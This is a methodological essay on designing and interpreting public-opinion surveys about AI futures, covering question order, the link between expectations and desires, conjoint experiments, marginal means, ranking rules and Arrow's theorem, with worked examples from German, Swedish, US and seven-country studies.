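The desire question also includes an alternative, because whether someone would choose a world depends on the other options. Today's AI is a simple comparison that everyone can picture. But someone might prefer a third option, such as the same technology arriving 40 years later, and these two questions won't reveal that.

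Both ends of each scale have a label, so nobody has to agree or disagree with a statement. This avoids a problem in the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. In 2023, 71% of its respondents supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition. The two figures add up to 108%, which suggests that some people agree with whatever statement they see.

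"Don't know" has to be separate from the middle of the scale. A 5 means that the scenario is as likely as not on the first question and that both worlds are equally attractive on the second, which is different from having no idea. Many people choose "don't know" when they can. In AIMS, 19% of respondents were uncertain whether AI development was too fast, too slow or about right. A respondent can also have no idea whether a scenario will happen and still be sure that she doesn't want it, so analysts should keep her second answer even when the first is missing.

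### Which question to ask first

Whether a survey asks first what people expect or what they want, the first question can affect the answer to the second. Someone who has just called a scenario almost certain may feel silly saying that she would choose something else. If she first says how much she wants it, she may then convince herself that it will happen.

The best solution is to randomly assign half the sample to say what they expect first and the other half to say what they want first. Each question then gets answers from people who haven't yet been asked the other. If 40% choose a scenario when a question comes first but only 30% choose it when the same question comes second, the order is affecting the answers, and the pollster should report both figures.

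If a survey has to use a single question order and is mainly meant to measure desires, it should probably ask about desires first. The order will then mostly distort the forecasts. When there are several scenarios, it also helps to ask all the questions of one kind before the other, as the interviewers in Ljubljana did with social changes, because people find it harder to match their answers when the earlier ones are several screens back.

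### Wishful thinking and adaptation

Changing the order of the questions only deals with effects caused by the questionnaire. Expectations and desires can also influence each other long before the survey. In *wishful thinking*, people consider an outcome more likely because they want it. In *adaptation*, people come to accept or even welcome an outcome because they think it will happen anyway.

What people want can influence what they expect, or the other way around, and both processes produce the same pattern. A man who wants and expects an economy run by AI may have started out wanting it and become too confident that it would come. Or he may have started out expecting it, seen no point in objecting, and begun to look forward to the free time. In Ljubljana, people generally expected what they wanted, and either process could have contributed to that. So could a third factor, such as trust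 in technology, which might make people both like a future full of machines and think it likely.

Researchers can separate the two with an experiment. To test for adaptation, they could change how likely the scenario seems and see whether people's desires change too. For example, half the respondents could read the AI researchers' forecast of an even chance by 2047, and the other half their forecast of an even chance by 2116. If more people in the first group choose the scenario, its apparent closeness has made it more acceptable. Both forecasts are genuine, but the survey team should explain to participants afterwards that they concern different events.

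Wishful thinking is harder to test, because most changes that make a scenario more attractive also change how plausible it is. Researchers could vary the government payment, making it worth half the average wage in one version and twice the average wage in the other. The larger payment should, if anything, look harder to finance, so if people still rate that version as more likely, wishful thinking is a good explanation. If they don't, the result is less informative, because wishful thinking and doubts about the cost could cancel out.

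Another possible test is to pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to ignore their hopes. But researchers can't score a forecast about 2045 until 2045, so this only works for events a year or two away.

Fear can have the opposite effect to wishful thinking if people think a disaster is likely because they can easily picture it. A survey might then find no overall link between what people want and what they expect, even though wishful thinking and fear had both affected their answers.

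### Two countries with the same expectations

Suppose a pollster asks both questions in two invented countries, A and B, and counts how many people expect the scenario, want it, do both, or do neither. A later comparison adds a third country, C.

| Country | Expect and want it | Expect but don't want it | Want but don't expect it | Neither | Total who expect it | Total who want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
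| A | 18% | 52% | 2% | 28% | 70% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 60% |

Asking only about expectations would show no difference between A and B, because 70% of people in each expect the scenario. But only 20% of people in A want it, compared with 60% in B. Among those who expect it, about a quarter want it in A (18 out of 70) and almost three-quarters do in B (50 out of 70). A company that took the 70% as approval would therefore be wrong about most of those people in A, though right about most of them in B.

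Publishing only the totals for both questions would show that difference but not the one between B and C. In both countries, 70% expect the scenario and 60% want it. In B, 20% expect it but don't want it. In C, 40% expect it but don't want it, and another 30% want it but don't expect it. Most people in B have expectations that match their wishes, while most people in C are either worried or disappointed.

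The full table, unlike the totals, also shows how closely the two answers are related. In A, 90% of those who want the scenario expect it (18 out of 20), compared with 65% of those who don't want it (52 out of 80). In B the figures are 83% and 50%. Wishful thinking and adaptation would both produce this pattern.

Some cells may be too small to use. In a sample of 1,000 people in A, only 20 would want the scenario without expecting it, too few for a pollster to say much about their age or politics. Comparing A with B also assumes that the questions mean the same thing in both countries, which is discussed in the section on sampling.

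### Why subtracting one answer from the other can mislead

Subtracting desire from expectation gives a single number for the gap between what people think is coming and what they want, but it again hides the difference between B and C. If expecting or wanting the scenario counts as 1 and not doing so as 0, the average gap is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in both B and C.

Subtracting one rating from the other also hides differences between individuals. Someone who gives the scenario 9 for likelihood and 9 for desire has a gap of zero, and so does someone who gives it 1 and 1, although the first person expects and wants the scenario and the second does neither. The two scales measure different things, so three points of likelihood can't cancel out three points of desire.

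Subtracting value ratings from likelihood ratings can give absurd results with real data. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked members of the German public how likely various developments were and whether they would be positive or negative. On scales from −100 to 100, AI as a helper with people's tasks scored 39 for likelihood and 18 for value, and AI destroying humanity scored −20 and −43. The gaps are nearly the same, about 22 points for the helper and 24 for the destruction of humanity, even though respondents rated the first as positive and the second as negative.

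Subtraction can also make the data noisier. If both ratings have the same spread and the same reliability $\rho$, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between people, and their correlation is $r$, the reliability of the difference is

$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

If the measures of what people expect and what they want each have a reliability of 0.7, and they correlate at 0.4, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. The more closely expectations follow desires, the larger the share of that difference that is noise.

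Analysts who want to know how the two answers relate to something else, such as support for a ban, can keep them separate in a regression:

$$\text{support} = b_0 + b_1 E + b_2 D + b_3 (E \times D)$$

Here $E$ is the expectation rating and $D$ the desire rating. The last term allows for people who don't want the scenario to support a ban more strongly if they also expect the scenario to happen. Using the gap between the ratings instead forces $b_1$ and $b_2$ to be equal and opposite and $b_3$ to be zero, which the analyst has no reason to assume.

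### The study of 71 statements

Brauner and colleagues asked about 71 short statements beginning "In 10 years, AI", which ranged from carrying out medical diagnoses to considering humans a threat. To cover society broadly, they made sure that the list included the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. Each participant rated a random 15 of the statements on five six-point scales:

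- how likely the development is within the next 10 years
- how risky it is for the respondent personally
- how harmful it is for society (which the researchers dropped from the analysis, because the answers were so similar to those on personal risk)
- how useful it is
- its overall value, worded as "Assuming this development comes true, would you consider it positive or negative"

The public sample came from a commercial panel and roughly matched the German population on age, gender, socio-economic status and region. After the researchers removed incomplete and careless responses, 1,100 people remained, though the paper's abstract gives 1,110. For the expert sample, they contacted about 450 AI researchers and asked them to pass the invitation on. The final sample of 119 people included 77 from Germany and 11 who claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

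The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. On average, the experts considered the developments more likely (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5) than the public did. Both groups rated the developments' overall value negatively on average, at −4 among experts and −20 among the public. These averages depend heavily on which statements were listed, so the results for individual statements are more useful.

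| In 10 years, AI… | Public: likelihood | Public: value | Experts: likelihood | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | −66 | 91 | −92 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | −51 | 61 | −67 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | −34 | 57 | 3 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 4 | 60 | 50 |
| improves our health | 20 | 24 | 69 | 56 |
| makes our society more sustainable | −3 | 8 | 32 | 67 |
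| increases the wealth of many people | −18 | −10 | 24 | 39 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −43 | −76 | −81 |

The first three rows resemble country A, because the public mostly expected and disliked these developments. Surveillance is a particularly clear example, since the public and the experts expected it about equally and both thought it bad.

About 230 members of the public but only about 25 experts rated each statement. If ratings of a single statement vary as much as ratings overall, the margin of error is roughly 8 points for the public and 24 for the experts. The gap between the two groups on extinction is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap in how likely they think self-driving cars are.

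Across all the statements, the two groups agreed somewhat more about which developments would be good than about which are likely. Their average ratings correlated at 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood.

Brauner and colleagues also averaged each person's ratings of likelihood and value. The correlation between the two averages was 0.04 among the public, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.39 among the experts. This difference doesn't show that only the experts are wishful thinkers, because averaging can hide wishful thinking. Someone who considers all the good developments likely and all the bad ones unlikely may end up near the middle on both averages, just as a neutral forecaster would. A better test would be whether the people who like a given development more also think it more likely. The researchers have published their data, so others could check this.

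The experts' correlation has other explanations too. People who expect AI to do a lot of good may be more likely to make a career of it. Or experts may have adapted what they want to what they expect. The study measured everything once and didn't vary anything about the statements, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

A stronger pattern was that people who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit (the correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts). A development can be both dangerous and useful, but Brauner and colleagues suspect that people adjust their judgements to avoid feeling torn. If so, people may also adjust their forecasts and desires to fit each other when a survey asks about both on the same page.

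### Whether "value" amounts to desire

An important strength of the value question is that it asks people to assume the development comes true, so someone can call AI-run courts a good thing without believing they will exist. This makes it much closer to a question about desired futures than a question about worry or excitement would be.

But people didn't have to choose between alternatives, and the question included no costs and didn't specify who would be in charge. Someone may think self-driving cars are positive and still prefer a town with good trams, or think something would be good for society but not want it for themselves. In the public sample, ratings of risk and benefit together explained 82% of the variation in value ratings, so the answers are probably best understood as a summary of pros and cons.

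Some people also seem not to have made the assumption. The public gave slightly negative values to AI increasing the wealth of many people (−10), creating many jobs (−5) and increasing social justice (−9), though hardly anyone is against all of these. Some respondents may have disliked the idea of AI being responsible, but it is at least as plausible that they doubted AI would have these effects, because the public also rated all three as unlikely. Respondents rated the value of each statement right after its likelihood, and a reminder in between to set likelihood aside might have helped.

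Even more strangely, people rated the destruction of humanity less negatively, at −43, than surveillance and criminal misuse. An average that high means that at least 28% of those who rated the statement didn't choose the most negative answer. Perhaps they didn't take it seriously, or were hurrying. The median member of the public took 9.8 minutes to complete the survey, which included 75 ratings, so they spent less than eight seconds on each on average. The scale also had no middle option and the paper mentions no "don't know", so people without a view had to lean one way or skip the question. Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

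The value ratings are therefore useful for finding out which developments people like more than others, but a developer or a government can't use them to work out what share of Germans would choose a given future.

### The comparison between Germany and China

A smaller study gives a real parallel to countries A and B. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 52 people from Germany and 60 from China rated statements from the same list. On average, the German participants thought the developments somewhat more likely (22 against 12), but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in value was much larger, averaging −12 among the Germans and 20 among the Chinese. Asking only about expectations would have made the two groups look fairly similar, though with so few people a real 10-point difference could easily fail to reach significance.

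Similar averages over dozens of statements can also hide large disagreements about particular ones, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The German participants mostly expected AI to make decisions about hiring and firing (53), while the Chinese participants mostly didn't (−38). But the Chinese participants scored higher than the Germans on expecting AI to help people have better relationships (38 against −15).

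The individual figures are very uncertain, however, because an average of about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese participants rated each statement. All the Germans who rated the statement that AI would know their secrets gave it the lowest possible value, but a dozen people of similar age and education could agree on that by chance.

The bigger problem is who took part. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. The median age was 25 in the German group and 28 in the Chinese group, and most participants had a degree. Over two-thirds of the Chinese participants were women, compared with about 40% of the Germans. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government might explain the more positive Chinese answers, but they didn't measure it. Their results are a good reason to ask both questions in a larger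 survey, but they are weak evidence of what Germans or Chinese people in general want.

### Surveys that ask mainly for forecasts

Some researchers ask only what people expect, which is reasonable if that is what they want to know. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The three groups predicted, among other things, how AI will affect society by 2040. Researchers can eventually check whether these forecasts were right, which they can't do with wishes. But it is a mistake to treat the forecasts as evidence of what people want.

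Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden to take a survey between June and October 2024, first online and then on paper, and 1,026 took part. They asked respondents whether AI development would lead to each of six outcomes, and asked those who thought so how soon, from less than a year to more than 20 years. Overall, 83% expected major medical advances, 41% a very large rise in unemployment, 40% a much better standard of living, 39% a serious deterioration of democracy, 34% superintelligent machines that humans can't control, and 28% machines that could do every job as well as people.

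The questions had no "don't know" option, so people who answered had to choose between "will" and "will not" even if they thought the chances were about even. Depending on the outcome, the results on timing leave out between 77 and 89 people who either skipped the question or expected the outcome but didn't give a date.

The survey didn't ask whether people wanted any of the six outcomes, but the researchers still sorted respondents into optimists (47%), ambivalents (42%) and sceptics (11%). The optimists tended to expect medical advances and better living standards and not to expect the harms. These labels assume that everyone agrees on which outcomes are good. That is safe for medicine, but someone who hates her job and trusts the state to support her might welcome mass unemployment, and expecting it would make her look less optimistic. The researchers excluded machines that can do every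 job from this analysis because they considered that outcome neither good nor bad in itself, but respondents' preferences about it would have been especially interesting.

The AIMS survey asked people both what they want from AI and what they expect. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) analyses its first three waves, one in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 US adults in total. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two years, and that human-level AI and superintelligence would each arrive in five.

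These forecasts are hard to interpret because the Sentience Institute chose not to define the three terms, to find out how people understood them. Many specialists would say that artificial general intelligence has to be at least roughly as capable as a human, yet the public expected it three years before human-level AI. Some respondents may have taken "general" to mean widely used.

The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never". For example, among Swedes who gave a date for machines that can do every job, the median was 11 to 15 years. But 72% of Swedish respondents thought it would never happen, so the median for the whole sample is "never".

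AIMS did give respondents definitions of "robots/AIs" and of "sentience", the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering, according to *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025). The researchers asked 2,401 people to imagine a future in which sentient AI is widespread, then to rate six forecasts from 1 to 5. People thought it most likely that sentient AIs would be research subjects (3.43 on average) or exploited for their labour (3.25), and least likely that humans would treat them cruelly (2.79).

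Three of the six questions mix forecasts with judgements. One asks to what extent, in this future world, it is "important to reduce the overall percentage of unhappy sentient robots/AIs". A respondent could predict what people will care about then or say what she thinks they should care about, and the average of 3.05 doesn't distinguish between the two.

Pauketat and colleagues also asked the same people how much they supported three proposed bans, on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, so they could compare each person's forecasts with their policy preferences. The correlations between support for the bans and the six forecasts ranged from −0.14 to 0. Even the strongest accounts for only about 2% of the variation in support, so knowing how someone expected humans to treat sentient AI would barely help predict whether they wanted to ban it. However, the forecasts assumed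 that sentient AI would exist, and people's views on whether it will exist at all might be more closely related to whether they want it.

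## Measuring trade-offs with choice experiments and rankings

When a survey asks about possible futures one at a time, people can say they want all of them. In the Ljubljana survey, almost everyone wanted science both to cure diseases such as cancer and to end war, but the interviewers never asked which they would do without. Separate questions about advanced AI would have the same problem. Many people would want AI to cure diseases soon and also want developers to spend decades testing it. Developers can't do both, and the answers wouldn't show which goal matters more to people.

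Researchers can learn which trade-offs people would make by having them choose between options that each lack something. They can vary the options at random, as in a conjoint experiment, or ask people to rank a short list.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features the researchers vary at random. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) worked out how to estimate the effect of each feature, and applied the method to voters' decisions and to attitudes towards immigrants. Louviere, Flynn and Carson argue that many studies described as conjoint analysis are really discrete choice experiments.

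Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study how people want AI to be regulated. They described each proposed regulation by three features:

| Feature | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: what the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Mode: who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
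| Level: where it would apply | National | International |

Three features with two values each give $2^3 = 8$ possible proposals. For each task, the survey software drew two different proposals at random and showed them side by side. A respondent might see a national safety regulation developed by technology firms next to an international innovation regulation developed by governments. If she wanted safety but distrusted firms, she would have to decide which mattered more to her. Respondents chose one proposal, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

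Each respondent completed nine of these tasks, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The topics came in random order, and each began with a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

A single choice reveals little, because the two proposals usually differ in more than one way. But the random draw pairs safety with government authorities about as often as it pairs innovation with them. Over thousands of choices, the other features therefore cancel out, and the analyst can calculate a *marginal mean* for each value of each feature:

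$$\text{marginal mean of safety} = \frac{\text{safety proposals that respondents chose}}{\text{safety proposals that respondents saw}}$$

If the objective made no difference, the marginal means of safety and innovation would both be 50%. In this experiment they were about 56% and 44%, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points.

That gap makes the preference for safety look weaker than it was. Each proposal had seven possible rivals, three of which shared its objective. When both proposals were about safety, the respondent had to choose one safety proposal and reject another, whatever she thought of safety. These tasks made up three-sevenths of the total and pulled both marginal means towards 50%. Without them, the share of choices that went to safety was

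$$\frac{0.563 - \frac{3}{7}\times 0.5}{\frac{4}{7}} \approx 0.61$$

When only one of the two proposals was about safety, respondents chose it about 61% of the time. A marginal mean depends on how often the paired options differ, so analysts shouldn't compare gaps from two conjoint experiments without checking how each one drew its pairs.

### What people in seven countries chose

The survey company Dynata ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from its online panels, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. The samples matched national quotas for age, gender and education as far as possible, and weights corrected for some of the remaining differences. The table gives the gap between the two marginal means in percentage points. A negative number means people leaned the other way, and "n.s." marks a gap that isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

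| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

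Respondents leaned towards safety in every country, but the gap fell just short of statistical significance in China (p = 0.072) and India. Lundgren and Tallberg mention only China's result in their main text and report India's in their supplement. Both gaps become significant without the survey weights. The weights matter a lot in India, where only 5% of respondents had a low level of education. To compensate, some of these respondents count as much as 17 average respondents, so India's figures depend heavily on a few people.

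The seven countries disagreed more about who should develop the regulation and where it should apply. Chinese respondents had the clearest preference for government authorities, while Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Only Chinese respondents clearly preferred national regulation.

The preference for safety was similar for policing (11.8 points), the workplace (12.1) and warfare (13.7). People had no clear preference between governments and firms for the workplace, but preferred governments for policing and warfare. They preferred international regulation most strongly for warfare (5.0 points, compared with about 2 in the other two areas).

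The ratings alone would have been much less informative. Average ratings for all eight proposals work out to between about 4.5 and 4.8 out of 7, so even the least popular was above the midpoint. A pollster with only these ratings might conclude that people like every kind of AI regulation about equally. Chinese respondents also rated all proposals more highly than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how Chinese respondents use rating scales. Forced choices avoid this problem, because someone who rates everything highly still has to reject half of the proposals.

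Here the choices and the ratings pointed the same way, but they don't always. Treger (2025) warns in *Changing the lens* that the results of a conjoint experiment can depend on whether researchers analyse the choices or the ratings, and that many studies report only the choices.

Some respondents paid little attention. Only 61% passed a check that told them to tick "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, and people chose the first proposal 56% of the time. Neither problem seems to have distorted the results much. Preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check, and each feature appeared in the first proposal as often as in the second.

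The order of the topics had a more worrying effect. The preference for government over firms was 4.0 points stronger in the second topic people saw than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the preference averaged only 2.9 points, respondents can have had hardly any preference for government in the first topic. They may have formed one during the survey, perhaps because reading about police surveillance or autonomous weapons made them trust firms less. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with the order.

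People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly. Left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices. In an analysis they had not planned, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, and the gap in favour of government was 8.6 points larger. This matters if most people who design AI policy come from the first group.

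### Whether policy is out of line with these preferences

Lundgren and Tallberg claim that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They estimated how often people would choose each of the eight proposals over a random alternative. An international safety regulation developed by governments came first, at about 59%. They compare it to the European Union's AI Act. A national innovation regulation developed by technology firms came last, at about 41%. They consider it close to the approach of the United States, which relies heavily on companies regulating themselves.

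For the United States, the claim depends almost entirely on safety. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and only slightly preferred government to firms. But they strongly preferred safety, and a government that puts innovation first seems to go against that preference.

The claim is weaker for China. Lundgren and Tallberg write that Chinese policy differs from what citizens want on the level of regulation and, to some extent, on its objective. Chinese policy does differ in these ways from the average preference across all seven countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and had no clear preference for safety, so their government's policy is much closer to their own answers than to that average.

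The wording may also have made respondents more likely to favor safety. The safety objective mentioned people and harms, while the innovation objective was the more abstract "technological innovation in AI". Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by describing concrete benefits before each set of tasks. But many people think of regulation as a way to prevent harm, and may have found it odd to regulate AI in order to strengthen innovation. They could choose safety as the purpose of regulation and still want the country as a whole to put innovation first.

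### Adapting the design to whole futures

Lundgren and Tallberg tested policy preferences, which don't reveal what future someone wants. Their survey's introduction also described AI as technology that guides self-driving cars, analyses medical data and automates factories, so respondents were probably not thinking about advanced AI.

The same method would work for futures if researchers replaced the features. Each option could begin with the same sentence, that AI systems have become better than people at most intellectual work, and then take one value from each row:

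| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Pace | The change took about 5 years / about 40 years |
| Control | A single company / many competing companies / an international public body controls the most capable systems |
| Livelihood | The government guarantees everyone a job / an income |
| Oversight | People have to approve the systems' important decisions / the systems make them without approval |

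This gives $2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ futures. Pollsters have already asked people directly to make the choice in the livelihood feature, as a later section describes.

The experiment would not need a large sample. If 1,000 people each made eight choices, the margin of error on the gap between the two paces would be about 2 points, judging by the precision of the American results above. Splitting 1,000 people between two wordings of a scenario gave a margin of about 6 points, because each person judged only one version.

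Besides changing the features, designers should tell people to suppose that each future has come true, as with a single scenario. They should also let people say, after each choice, that they would rather keep AI as capable as it is today. Otherwise someone who hates both futures will look like a supporter of the one she hates less. Finally, in some tasks they could ask which future is more likely instead of which one people would choose. The results might show, for example, that people choose futures with a public body 60% of the time when asked what they want, but only 25% when asked what they expect.

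A list of four features leaves respondents to imagine as much detail as a short statement does, though, and some combinations will seem strange to them. If designers remove the strangest combinations, the features will no longer vary independently. For example, if the 5-year pace never appears with a public body, its marginal mean will partly reflect what people think of companies.

### A marginal mean is not a majority

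A marginal mean can be above 50% for something that most people don't want, so it doesn't show majority support.

Suppose survey software shows people two randomly drawn futures and they choose the one they prefer. The futures have only two features, the speed of AI development and who governs AI, and each feature has two equally frequent values. Of the people surveyed, 60% prefer fast development but choose first by who governs, and consider speed only if who governs is the same in both futures. The other 40% prefer slow development and choose first by speed. If the two futures are identical, people pick one at random.

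The 40% are simple to work out. Half the time, a slow future faces a fast one, and they always choose the slow one. The rest of the time it faces another slow one, and wins half of those contests. They therefore choose slow futures with a frequency of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

For the 60%, half of the pairs differ in who governs. The slow future has the government they like in half of these pairs, so it wins half of them. In the other pairs, who governs is the same and speed decides. The slow future then loses to every fast one and ties with every slow one:

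$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.375$$

The marginal mean of slow development is the average over both groups:

$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.375 = 0.525$$

Options with slow development are chosen 52.5% of the time and those with fast development 47.5%, although 60% of people prefer fast development. Removing pairs of identical options makes the result slightly more misleading, because it raises the figure for slow development to 53.3%. Slow development comes out ahead because the minority who prefer it care more about speed than the majority do, and a marginal mean combines how many people want something with how much it affects their choices.

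Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that this is a general problem. They examine the *average marginal component effect*, which measures how much a change in one feature raises or lowers the chance that people choose an option. For features with two values, it is essentially the gap between the marginal means. They show that it can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is perfectly rational, and that political scientists have often misread it as that preference.

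Defenders of the method reply that the estimate correctly measures how a policy changes a party's share of the vote, rather than how many people prefer that policy. If two parties competed with programmes drawn at random from the example, a party that switched from fast to slow development would gain 5 points of the vote on average, because it would win over people who care about speed and lose few of those who care more about who governs. Anyone predicting elections needs to know this, and counting how many people prefer each speed would not reveal it.

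Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, points out that researchers use conjoint experiments both to learn what respondents prefer and to estimate how a feature affects which option they choose. The right quantity to calculate depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know whether most citizens prefer slow development should ask them directly, or look only at pairs of futures that differ only in speed.

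The same caution applies to the 12-point gap between safety and innovation. Suppose every respondent has consistent preferences, and prefers either safety or innovation when the two proposals are otherwise the same. If everyone who prefers safety decides on this feature first, and everyone who prefers innovation decides on it last, only about 38% of people would need to prefer safety to produce the gap. In the opposite case, about 98% would. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but it can't be worked out from the average. Of the seven countries, only the United Kingdom has a gap large enough to imply a majority for safety whatever people decide on first, and only barely, ignoring sampling error.

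The data could narrow this range. Respondents compared 128,151 pairs of proposals, and in about one in seven pairs (roughly 18,000), the two proposals differed only in their objective. If most people chose safety in those pairs, the case that a majority prefers safety would be much stronger.

### The winner can depend on the counting rule

If there are only a few futures to compare, researchers can write a full scenario for each and ask people to rank them. Each person provides a complete ranking, but researchers still have to decide how to combine the rankings.

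Take three futures. In S, development stops at today's AI. In T, companies build only limited tools. In F, they build superintelligence as fast as they can. Suppose people rank them like this:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | S | T | F |
| 35% | F | T | S |
| 25% | T | S | F |

S wins with 40% of first choices, and T comes last. A pollster who asked people to pick their favourite, as Tegmark did with 12 scenarios, would report that stopping is the most popular future. S would also win a second round between the top two, beating F by 65% to 35%, because the people who ranked T first would switch to S.

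T wins instead when the futures are compared in pairs. It beats S by 60% to 40%, because the 35% who want superintelligence would rather have limited tools than nothing. It also beats F by 65% to 35%.

T also wins under the *Borda count*, in which, as Nitzan and Nitzan explain, each option gets one point for every option ranked below it. With three futures, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. Per 100 voters, the scores are:

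- T: $40 \times 1 + 35 \times 1 + 25 \times 2 = 125$
- S: $40 \times 2 + 35 \times 0 + 25 \times 1 = 105$
- F: $40 \times 0 + 35 \times 2 + 25 \times 0 = 70$

Stopping (S) has 40% of first choices, so a newspaper could correctly report that "more people favour stopping than any other option", but not that it is most people's favourite. The newspaper could also correctly report that "most people prefer limited tools to stopping". These two headlines could give readers opposite ideas of what the public wants.

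The Borda count rewards options that nobody ranks last. That may be an advantage in a survey about shared futures, since everyone has to live in the same future. But LibreTexts' *Majority Criterion* lists two flaws in the method. It favours candidates who are acceptable to everyone but nobody's favourite, and it lets voters help their favourite by ranking its main rival lower than they honestly would.

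In the example, the 40% who want to stop could rank T last to lower its score. If between 20 and 35 of every 100 voters did this, S would win. If all 40 did, F, the future they like least, would win with 110 points. People have little reason to answer tactically in an ordinary poll, but they might if they knew a company would train its models on the result.

The designers can also change the result without meaning to. Suppose they add a fourth scenario, in which development stops and governments also delete today's most capable systems, and everyone ranks it directly below S. With three points for first place, S now scores 205 and T 185, so S wins. Nobody has changed their mind about S or T, and 60% still prefer T to S. A survey with four pessimistic scenarios and one optimistic one could therefore produce a different Borda winner from a survey with the opposite mix, even if respondents answer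 both honestly.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Comparing futures in pairs avoids that problem, but it doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose a third of people rank the futures S-T-F, a third T-F-S and a third F-S-T. Two-thirds then prefer S to T, two-thirds prefer T to F, and two-thirds prefer F to S. Whichever future a government picks, there is another that two-thirds of its citizens prefer. Zwicker's *The voters' paradox* represents such cases as a diagram of arrows between the options, each labelled with the size of the majority. Here the arrows form a circle, and VoteDemocracy's *Complexities of Majority Voting* calls such majority preferences cyclical.

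No cycle can occur if everyone has a favourite point on a scale from less AI to more and likes futures less the further they are from it. If these people are lined up by how much AI their favourite future has, the favourite of the person in the middle wins the pairwise contests. In the earlier example, that favourite is T. The cycle above depends on the third who rank limited tools last, perhaps because they think limited tools would bring surveillance and job losses without the cures that superintelligence could find. Researchers can check how many people think this way before deciding whether cycles are a real concern.

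The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no counting rule escapes all of these problems. *Arrow's theorem* concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group. If a rule has to give a complete and consistent group ranking whatever order people put the options in, it can't meet all three of these conditions:

- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers T to S, the group ranking puts T above S.
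- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Whether the group ranks T above S depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts a third option.
- *No dictator.* No single person's ranking decides the group's ranking regardless of what everyone else wants.

The Borda count violates the second condition, as the extra scenario showed. Majority votes on each pair satisfy all three conditions, but they don't give a consistent ranking when there is a cycle.

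Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so researchers could avoid it by asking people to rate each future and adding up the ratings. But this assumes that one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's, which is hard to defend when Chinese respondents give higher ratings to everything. Ratings also let people score every future highly without making trade-offs between them.

Every rule for combining rankings has drawbacks, so researchers should choose one before they see the answers and explain why it suits the decision. They should also publish how many people gave each ranking, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. With three futures, a small table can show all six possible rankings. With ten, there are more than 3.6 million, but researchers can still publish the results for all 45 pairs of futures.

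## Sampling and comparing countries

However researchers combine answers, the result describes a country only if the respondents represent its population. To compare two countries, researchers also need people in both to understand the questions and use the answer scales in the same way. Increasing the sample size doesn't ensure any of these conditions.

### Who answers and who is missing

For a *probability sample*, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a population register or a list of home addresses. They can include people who never go online by visiting, phoning or writing to them. They still miss people who live on the street or in places too dangerous to visit, and those who refuse. Only about a quarter of the Swedes whom Fors Connolly and colleagues invited took part, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to accept.

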